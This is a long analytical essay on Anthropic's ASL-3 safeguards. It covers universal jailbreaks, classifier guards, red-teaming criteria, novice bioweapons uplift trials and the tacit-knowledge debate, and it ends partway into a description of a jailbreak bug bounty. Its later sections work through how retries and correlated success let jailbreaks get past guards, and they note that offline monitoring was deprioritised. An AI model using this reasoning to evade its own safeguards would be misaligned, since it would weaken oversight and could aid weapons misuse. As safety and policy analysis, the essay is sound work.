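# Why Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards target universal jailbreaks and end-to-end bioweapons help

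## What the ASL-3 deployment standard required

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard is a level of protection against misuse that Anthropic set for models that might give people serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model. The company designed its safeguards mainly to prevent someone with little training from finding a way around them that works on nearly every question, and so getting help through a whole weapons project. It did not commit to stopping every harmful answer.

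The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. The company wrote the rules, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards meet them. The first version dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 the company rewrote the policy to set the outcomes that safeguards must achieve instead of listing specific controls. Version 2.2, in effect from May 14, 2025, governed the launch of Opus 4.

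### Thresholds, jailbreaks and guards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets Capability Thresholds in advance and matches each with a set of Required Safeguards. A Capability Threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes too risky for its existing safeguards. The policy defines CBRN-3, the threshold behind the Opus 4 decision, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for instance) to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Specialists call this kind of help uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools.

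Anthropic worried that a model beyond this threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to state weapons programmes with expert teams. Anthropic expected this higher threshold to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet specified.

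A model at CBRN-3 needed two kinds of protection. The ASL-3 Security Standard guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without any safeguards. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse by people who reach the model through Anthropic's products.

Anthropic released every model before Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard, which defended against weapons questions mainly by training the model to refuse them. Users can often defeat such refusals with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on most questions in a forbidden field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes many universal jailbreaks as widely known and effective against the refusals of most AI models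 at the time. ASL-3 therefore added classifier guards, which are separate AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a defined class of content. An attacker now has to get past both the guards and the model's own training, and still get a usable answer.

### Why Opus 4 came under the standard

Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had fallen far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay under ASL-2, though it had shown some improvement on test tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet established that the model required them. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed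 them and to start finding their faults early.

In testing, Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks. Some of the company's outside red-teamers (people invited to attack a system to find its weaknesses) reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a sibling model, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

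The policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic's announcement presented the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a proactive choice made out of caution. But in the companion report, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the standard, which is enough to trigger the safeguards under the policy, so the choice was probably less free than the announcement implied. Anthropic had not settled whether Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold when it applied the safeguards, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing put the model below that threshold. It did determine that the model did not need ASL-4.

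### The wording and the seven criteria

When a model falls under the Deployment Standard, Anthropic has to evaluate whether its measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic set itself seven criteria for showing this:

1. Threat modelling: make a compelling case that it has sufficiently mapped the ways in which an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system.
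2. Defence in depth: build a series of layers, each meant to catch attempts that slip past the one before.
3. Red-teaming: show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to draw out, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm.
4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and repair jailbreaks and other breaches before they meaningfully increase that ability.
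5. Monitoring: name in advance the evidence that would show the system operating within the accepted range of risk, and review it regularly.
6. Trusted users: set conditions for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards, and make up the difference with other controls.
7. Third-party environments: document how models that run on a partner's systems will meet the same criteria.

None of the seven criteria contains a number. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic explains that it didn't set a required number of testing hours or a pass mark because the right mark depends on other factors, such as how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. The criteria therefore trade off against one another. A company that finds and fixes breaches within days can tolerate more of them than one that takes months.

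Outsiders can check some of the standard's requirements more easily than others. For the threat modelling criterion, the public safeguards report contains a summary and a note that the details are internal. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of the most likely routes to a weapon would help people trying to build one. But every later judgment about which attacks matter depends on that threat model.

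### How Anthropic read "robust"

The word "robust" does not specify how much protection is enough, and Anthropic acknowledged that there may be several reasonable ways to interpret it. The company took the standard to require finding the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" from an AI model's help to a person having and using a CBRN weapon, and putting "significant obstacles" in those paths.

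This test is qualitative because Anthropic had no sound basis for a numerical target, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. It was "not yet empirically established" whether AI would help individuals obtain such weapons. Anthropic knew of no solid real-world statistics on which to base an estimate, and did not think anyone could yet speak confidently about the probability of a catastrophe by this route or the expected damage.

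Anthropic also considered two stricter readings of the standard. The first would require it to guard against any path to harm, including paths much less likely than those it had focused on and in some cases far harder to block. The second would require safeguards that were 100% effective against the threats it had identified. Anthropic rejected both because the policy doesn't state that the standard is so strict, and its provisions on rapid remediation and monitoring imply that attackers will sometimes get through. The policy also describes its approach to risk as "proportional" and "iterative", and Anthropic argued that extraordinarily restrictive measures would do more harm than good and could draw effort away from its other work on reducing risk.

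The standard's rules about fast repairs are a good argument that it didn't require perfection, because a company that plans for repairs expects some safeguards to fail. They are a much weaker argument that it didn't require covering every path to harm, because they don't determine which threats a company may leave out of its main analysis. To justify leaving threats out, Anthropic has to rely on proportionality, which is a judgment about benefits and drawbacks, and on the word "sufficiently" in the threat-modelling criterion.

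Another argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that they were widely accessible when Anthropic made the commitment, and almost anyone could use them. The company describes them as "by far the clearest and most compelling avenue to catastrophic misuse" and says its aim in defining the standard was to make this no longer true. A reader of the 2025 policy could hardly have worked that out unaided, because none of the seven criteria mentions universal jailbreaks. However, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the policy required Anthropic to follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and to try to clarify the point in the next update. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, though it did publish the interpretation for others to criticise.

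### What the company left out of scope

In the announcement, Anthropic described the new measures as "narrowly focused". Their particular object is help with extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows, meaning the whole chain of steps from planning a weapon to having it. Three things lay outside their aim:

- issues unrelated to CBRN weapons;
- jailbreaks that are not universal;
- the extraction of commonly available single pieces of information, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent.

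Other Anthropic policies and safeguards cover some of what the standard excludes. The Usage Policy forbids many harmful uses unrelated to CBRN weapons, and the training to refuse dangerous requests stayed in place when the new safeguards were added. Anthropic also says the ASL-3 measures often withhold the single facts covered by the third exclusion, though the standard doesn't require it.

The standard covered CBRN threats, but the new real-time classifiers covered less at launch than the announcement might suggest. According to a footnote in the companion report, they initially dealt only with biological weapons, while Anthropic considered extending them to some other CBRN threats.

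### Harm counted from 2023

Both the deployment standard and the CBRN-3 threshold count only added harm, with 2023 as the baseline. Under the standard, Anthropic defines harm as what highly capable AI adds compared with a world in which attackers had the sorts of tools available in 2023. For the threshold, assessors compare what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with 2023 online resources. They assume that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no initial specialised expertise. Anthropic concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and offers it mainly to clarify what the threshold means.

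Because the baseline is fixed at 2023, help that a model gives still counts as harm even if a competitor's model gives it too. If the baseline moved with the market, each capable model that any company released would make the next one seem to add less harm, and total risk could rise without any single model accounting for the increase.

Anthropic's documents use slightly different baselines for comparison. The announcement uses what is possible "without large language models", while the red-teaming criterion uses "other available tools" and specifies no year. The 2025 policy also said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, on the ground that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small.

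### What the guards block and what Anthropic vouches for

Anthropic writes that the classifiers "aim to block all uses of concern", including uses that might need only a brief period of guidance, so the exclusions do not permit short dangerous exchanges. The classifiers assess each exchange as it happens and do not need to wait for a long project to take shape.

Anthropic's tests before release partly support this. On material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, the safeguards blocked either the prompt or the answer in every case. On two outside question sets, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of questions, respectively. Anthropic had not expected 100% on these sets because both exclude the most hazardous material. The tests measured whether the safeguards catch dangerous questions, not whether a determined attacker can get past them.

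Anthropic is more confident in its safeguards against attackers who need extended help than against those who need only a little. Its case that the safeguards suffice assumes an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a jailbreak that keeps working from one question to the next. The company claims to have greatly reduced the risk from publicly available jailbreaks of that kind. It believes the safeguards also significantly reduce the risk from an attacker who could get enough from a short exchange, but finds it "harder to be assured" of this. It acknowledges that protection is also lower against routes to a weapon other than those it has concentrated on. Anthropic considers these other threats less likely, though it admits it may be wrong about their relative likelihood, and it interprets the standard as not requiring strong assurance against them.

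Three hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a user asks a dangerous question and a safeguard blocks the reply, so the system has worked. In the second, a user finds a trick that gets the model to answer that one question but no others. The safeguard has failed, but Anthropic, as it understands the standard, has not violated it. In the third, a trick circulates openly on the internet, works on most questions in the field, and leaves the answers nearly as good as an unguarded model's. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to make this third kind of failure rare, and has undertaken to detect and fix it quickly.

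### The standard since February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that one developer's caution cannot keep the overall risk low if others press ahead without strong safeguards. The CBRN-3 threshold, now called CB-1, covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage but no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons.

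The new version of the deployment standard is one of the policy's recommendations to the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its model weights will make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require restricting what the model does or detecting misuse quickly, along with a strong case that such measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". With the words "reliably" and "sustainably", the policy itself now includes much of what Anthropic had earlier supplied by interpretation. On a natural reading, a jailbreak is not reliable if it works on one question and fails on the next, or sustainable if it stops working once the company has found and patched it.

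The commitment became weaker as its wording became clearer. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifier guards at least as robust as the original ones. It expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but "cannot make guarantees" because conditions change and attackers keep adapting.

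The rewritten policy still emphasizes universal jailbreaks. It requires periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, called Risk Reports, in which Anthropic addresses highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks first, then other variants of the threat. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the sentence about reliable and sustained circumvention word for word. Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2, 2026.

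## Why the concern is a long project and not a single answer

Anthropic focuses on jailbreaks that keep working because it believes that someone without expert training would need weeks or months of difficult work to make a biological weapon, and would need a model's help many times along the way. On that view, an attacker who extracts one forbidden answer is still a long way from a weapon. If this belief is wrong, a safeguard that tolerates brief failures might let through all the help an attacker needs.

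### The work and its bottlenecks

When Anthropic tested Opus 4, it looked at processes that require knowledge and skill, fail easily, and often contain one or more bottlenecks that can hold up the whole project. It mainly studied whether a model could help someone through a long series of such steps, and contrasted this with "single prompt-and-response threat models", in which one answer is enough to cause harm.

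Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the reasons. Knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons far more than work on radiological or nuclear ones, which depend more on obtaining materials. Anthropic also thinks it would probably take many chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give defenders a chance to notice them in time.

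In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that a non-expert would need help across dozens of queries over weeks or months. By February 2026, it expected the key threat to take months.

A novice attacker would need a model that answers reliably for as long as the project lasts. The novice can't write down every question at the start, because many questions come up only when something goes wrong. General instructions are of little use at that point, and the novice needs advice about the particular failure. And because the work has bottlenecks, a novice who gets good help with nine steps out of ten may still produce nothing.

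Bottlenecks can also count against the premise, because someone who can manage every step but one needs help only with that step, and might get it in a single exchange. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for people who would get stuck at many steps than for trained scientists.

### Who advised Anthropic

Anthropic says it developed its threat models, which describe who might attack and how, with help from the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also drew on an expert workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers. The February 2026 Risk Report names the same three organisations.

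Anthropic hasn't published what these advisers told it, and it warns that its public summary is not a full account or defence of the threat models. Based on its consultations, it says its assumptions are "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk". An outsider can't check that judgment without knowing which routes to a weapon the experts considered, how long they thought each would take, or where they disagreed.

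The advisers also helped test the models. Deloitte's staff graded the planning trial described below and spent three days probing Opus 4 for dangerous knowledge, and SecureBio helped write several of the virology tests. This overlap is unsurprising because few organisations have the expertise for this work, but it means Anthropic's tests are not a fully independent check on its threat models. Outsiders can get better evidence from experiments that measured what novices could do with AI help, first on paper and then in a laboratory.

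### Two days to draft a plan

Anthropic argued that a model's quiz score doesn't adequately measure how much the model contributes to biological risk. It wanted trials with real people and a comparison between the model and the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. Such trials were uncommon among AI companies. In a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

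For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

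The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the internet-only score, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant, with or without a model, made critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. The Opus 4 group would have needed to average 70% to reach 2.8 times the control score. Its score of 63% is hardly distinguishable from 70% with so few people and such wide margins of error, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

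No model could have reached the higher figure, an uplift of 5 times, in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect plan would have scored only four times that. The trial could clear a model, as it helped to clear Sonnet 4, or leave the question open, but it was poorly suited to showing that a model was clearly dangerous.

The critical failures fit Anthropic's view of the process as a series of steps with bottlenecks. An average score rises whenever a participant gets another step right, but a real project stops at the first step that nobody can fix. A group could therefore more than double its score without producing a workable plan, as happened here.

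Written plans can show that novices with a model found and organised more of the right information than novices with a search engine, but not whether they could obtain the materials, do the hands-on work, recognise a failed experiment or keep going for months. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, and says it relies on a probabilistic model to estimate what such scores mean in the real world. The scores could overstate what novices can do, because a plan that looks sound may be beyond its writer's skill. They could also understate it, because a persistent person might discover and correct a flaw that made the plan fail the grading.

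Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards. That is sensible if the only question is which safeguards to apply, but as a result, the Risk Report's table of Opus 4.6's abilities uses the planning score of a model released nine months earlier.

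### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The largest test of novices doing the physical work took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers.

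Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. They were given a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, and they had to work out the rest. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

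Few people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in that task was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%.

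Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

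The trial was too small for such low success rates. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So the trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The study gives some support to the sustained-guidance premise. People with constant access to the best available models and a stocked laboratory spent two months on separate parts of the work, and about 95% of them still did not complete the core sequence. They averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions a typical participant attended, far more than the dozens Anthropic assumed.

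However, people in the AI group who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Extra help may still have been useful, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. But this result is a reason not to treat the number of queries as a measure of how much help someone has received.

The conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could not study outside their sessions and had only eight weeks. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

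*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular small protein. The researchers saw some sign that AI helped, but the result was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people.

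Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from non-scientific fields to answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds to do longer coding tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

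The measured benefit shrinks from about four times on test questions to two and a half times on written plans and perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory. These figures measure different things, so they are not points on one scale, but they suggest that impressive test scores overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory in 2025. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalled that OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

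Forecasters also expected a bigger effect in the laboratory. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Although this estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, it shows why even an uncertain effect on novices deserves attention.

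### A complete plan from one session

Anthropic raises an objection to its own premise. A novice might use a model briefly to make a detailed plan, then spend months carrying it out without further help. In that case, a jailbreak would need to work only while the novice was planning. Anthropic says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this is, and the February 2026 Risk Report repeats this.

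The company replies that an attacker who has months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from one short exchange. It therefore "provisionally excluded" threats that don't involve sustained use of a model from its main analysis. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a short exchange is harmless. A project can take months and need AI for only part of that time, because textbooks, videos and practice might supply the rest. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

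The objection also fits poorly with Anthropic's testing. In the planning trial, people spent two days using a model to plan work they would never carry out, which is close to the situation the company set aside. Anthropic still let the result influence which safeguards Opus 4 received.

The best evidence for Anthropic's reply is that every plan in the trial had critical failures. Someone who followed such a plan would eventually run into a mistake and have to work out what was wrong. The laboratory trial also suggests that novices who can't tell good advice from bad gain little from getting all of it at once. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

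But this evidence comes from 2025 models and depends on their mistakes. If a later model can write a plan without critical failures, a novice has less reason to come back for more help. The Active Site trial can't settle this because it compared eight weeks of AI access with none. A more direct test would add a third group that used a model for a single session and then worked with the internet alone. If that group did nearly as well as people with continuous access, the premise that novices need sustained help would be doubtful.

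If an attacker can succeed without long access to the model, Anthropic still relies on its safeguards, though with less confidence, and on the tendency of jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. In one Anthropic trial, novices who planned with a jailbroken model did no better than a group that had only the internet. Anthropic says it intends to monitor its assumptions, including how long an attacker would need access.

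### When one request does the work of dozens

When Anthropic wrote of "dozens of queries", most people used a model by asking a question, reading the reply and asking another. Models can now also work as agents, taking a goal, using software tools and carrying out many steps before returning to the user. The number of messages the user sends is then a poor measure of how much work the model has done.

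In two of Anthropic's tests, an agent has to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. It succeeds only if it gets every part right. Anthropic set 0.80 as the score that would indicate ASL-3 abilities. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other, with five attempts at each. Anthropic reported best scores of 0.89 and 0.91 in its February 2026 Risk Report. These agents produced designs and instructions on a computer, and nobody tested whether a novice could follow them.

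Other researchers have found similar changes in the use of specialised software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found that agents could begin to operate biological software tools, which might reduce the expertise users need. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own, and points to growing capabilities for experts as well as wider access for others.

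"Dozens of queries" is therefore a poor measure of help today, but part of the reasoning behind it still holds. An agent that runs for hours produces a lot of text, which classifier guards can inspect however many messages the user sent. A jailbreak would have to work for the whole run. The agent also has no lab results unless someone provides them, so a novice whose experiment fails has to come back with a description or a photograph. The premise depends on how often the person must return for advice on real results.

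Laboratory automation could reduce that need too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the equipment that performs it. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. However, people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work. For now, an attacker without access to such a laboratory still has to do the work by hand.

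In February 2026, Anthropic had "high uncertainty" about whether its most capable models met the threshold for significantly helping novices. By the time of its August Risk Report, it was acting as though they did, according to a summary carried by the trading platform Webull. This change makes the safeguards more important, but we can't tell from it whether the help would come in one session or over several months.

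### How much depends on hands-on skill

Many biologists doubt that written advice of any length can make a novice competent. They point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through experience and find hard to put into words. If the need for this knowledge is a high barrier, even a perfect universal jailbreak would help a novice less than Anthropic fears, though novices could get further with written help than the planning trial's caveats suggest if the barrier is low.

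Anthropic has not taken a firm side on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The experts it surveyed for the Opus 4 tests generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought people overstated the barrier. The company funded longer studies of the question, and in February 2026 it still listed the disagreement among its reasons for being unsure how much risk its models pose.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, which creates a false sense of security. They begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and with earlier efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language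 model can describe it in words. They report that in conversations, three models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from commercially available synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence supports the claim that models could explain the work accurately, but it is much weaker on whether a novice could do it. One man's success with explosives shows that a determined individual can learn difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and work with living material can go wrong in different ways. The Active Site participants had newer models than Brent and McKelvey used, and nearly all of the participants failed to complete the core tasks.

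That result is the best recent evidence for the sceptics. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does, which would explain why participants valued video so highly. They also found that the AI group thought the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without AI increasingly thought it would have helped them. The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* makes an older version of the sceptical case, stressing the "tricks of the trade" that specialists need for unusual procedures.

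Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years, and they accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because that would mean examining actual routes to a weapon. The Active Site results fit part of the argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had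 expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit skill.

A later analysis of the same trial suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures that observers had blamed on poor manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way of joining them, a problem they could solve entirely at a computer.

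The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper figure because those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. The people who chose well may also have been more capable to begin with.

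The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Their finding strengthens the one-session objection, because choosing the pieces was a single decision that a better model could have got right in one exchange. But choosing the pieces was only one part of the work, and most of the people who assembled the DNA correctly still did not complete the core sequence.

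## What makes a jailbreak universal, and how that was tested

Anthropic calls an attack a highly effective universal jailbreak if it has two properties that matter to someone who needs help throughout a long project:

- Transfer: the same strategy works across questions about the weapons uses that the guards target.
- Preserved quality: the answers stay nearly as specific, detailed, helpful and correct as those of a model without safeguards.

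Anthropic places universality and effectiveness on a "continuous spectrum" and expects an attacker to gain more from a jailbreak that covers more questions and damages the answers less. No particular score makes a jailbreak universal or highly effective. A jailbreak that slightly lowers the quality of the model's answers may still count, and Anthropic admits that it is often unclear whether the loss is small enough.

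*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's guards, explains that answers have to be reliably accurate to help a novice, who usually can't check a scientific claim.

### Four invented jailbreaks

| Jailbreak | Transfer | Quality of answers | Under Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on one question and no other | Almost none | Full | Not universal |
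| Works on every question but garbles the answers | Full | Poor | Universal, but not highly effective |
| Works on half the questions | Partial | Full | Unclear |
| Works on every question in full | Full | Full | Highly effective and universal |

A jailbreak that garbles the model's answers could leave a novice worse off than having no jailbreak, because the novice may spend weeks following bad instructions. An expert would be better able to spot the errors and use the rest.

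A jailbreak that works on half the questions is the hardest to classify, because a count of answered questions doesn't show how much the unanswered ones matter. The attacker loses little if textbooks cover them, but the project stops if they include a bottleneck.

Anthropic's own definitions of a universal jailbreak also differ. Sharma and colleagues require it to work on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, while under the May 2025 safeguards report it only has to work on the majority. For an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, Anthropic defined universal as getting answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. A jailbreak that works on 60% of questions would meet some of these definitions but not others.

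In 2026 Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. One score measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, and it is lower if an expert has to separate the good outputs from the bad. A separate score measures how many different tasks the technique works on. According to the draft, a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, but Anthropic can also raise the rating of a narrow technique if a single output is dangerous enough. The case for ASL-3's focus on universal jailbreaks depends on single answers about biological weapons rarely being that dangerous.

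### Thirty questions in a row

A jailbreak that usually works might still fail to answer every question a project requires. Suppose a method succeeds on each question with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it answers all n questions is p^n. With p = 0.9 and n = 30, that is about 4%. For an even chance of getting all thirty answers, the method would have to work about 98% of the time.

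That calculation allows the attacker one try per question. With k tries, the chance of answering a given question at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of answering all n questions is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n. A much worse method, with p = 0.5, has about one chance in a billion of answering all thirty questions on the first try. With ten tries per question, the chance rises to about 97%. The attacker would need only about sixty prompts on average, or two per question.

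A long list of questions is therefore not much of a barrier by itself, but the 97% figure assumes that each retry succeeds or fails independently. If the guards block a subject however the attacker phrases the question, all ten tries will fail. A method that always works on half the questions and never on the others also has an average success rate of 50%, but no number of retries will complete the list. Correlation can also help the attacker. If a method has a 90% chance of beating the guards on every question and a 10% chance of beating them on none, its chance of getting all thirty answers is 90%, compared with 4% if success on each question were independent. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because its successes are correlated in this way.

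Retries also take time, and how much depends on the kind of failure. A refusal is obvious, so the attacker loses only a few seconds, but a wrong or incomplete answer may look fine until an experiment fails, and a novice could lose weeks before learning that they needed to retry. Poor answers may therefore protect better than refusals against a patient novice.

Finally, Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts. It can look for users who keep setting off the guards, and in 2025 it also planned to search past traffic with slower, more powerful classifiers. By February 2026 Anthropic had put less emphasis on this offline monitoring, which it hadn't found "actionable enough to prioritize". That makes it harder to assume that anyone would notice a user whose prompts keep getting blocked.

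### Two months of paid attempts

Anthropic's first large test of these ideas ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They estimate that 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the guards at least three times.

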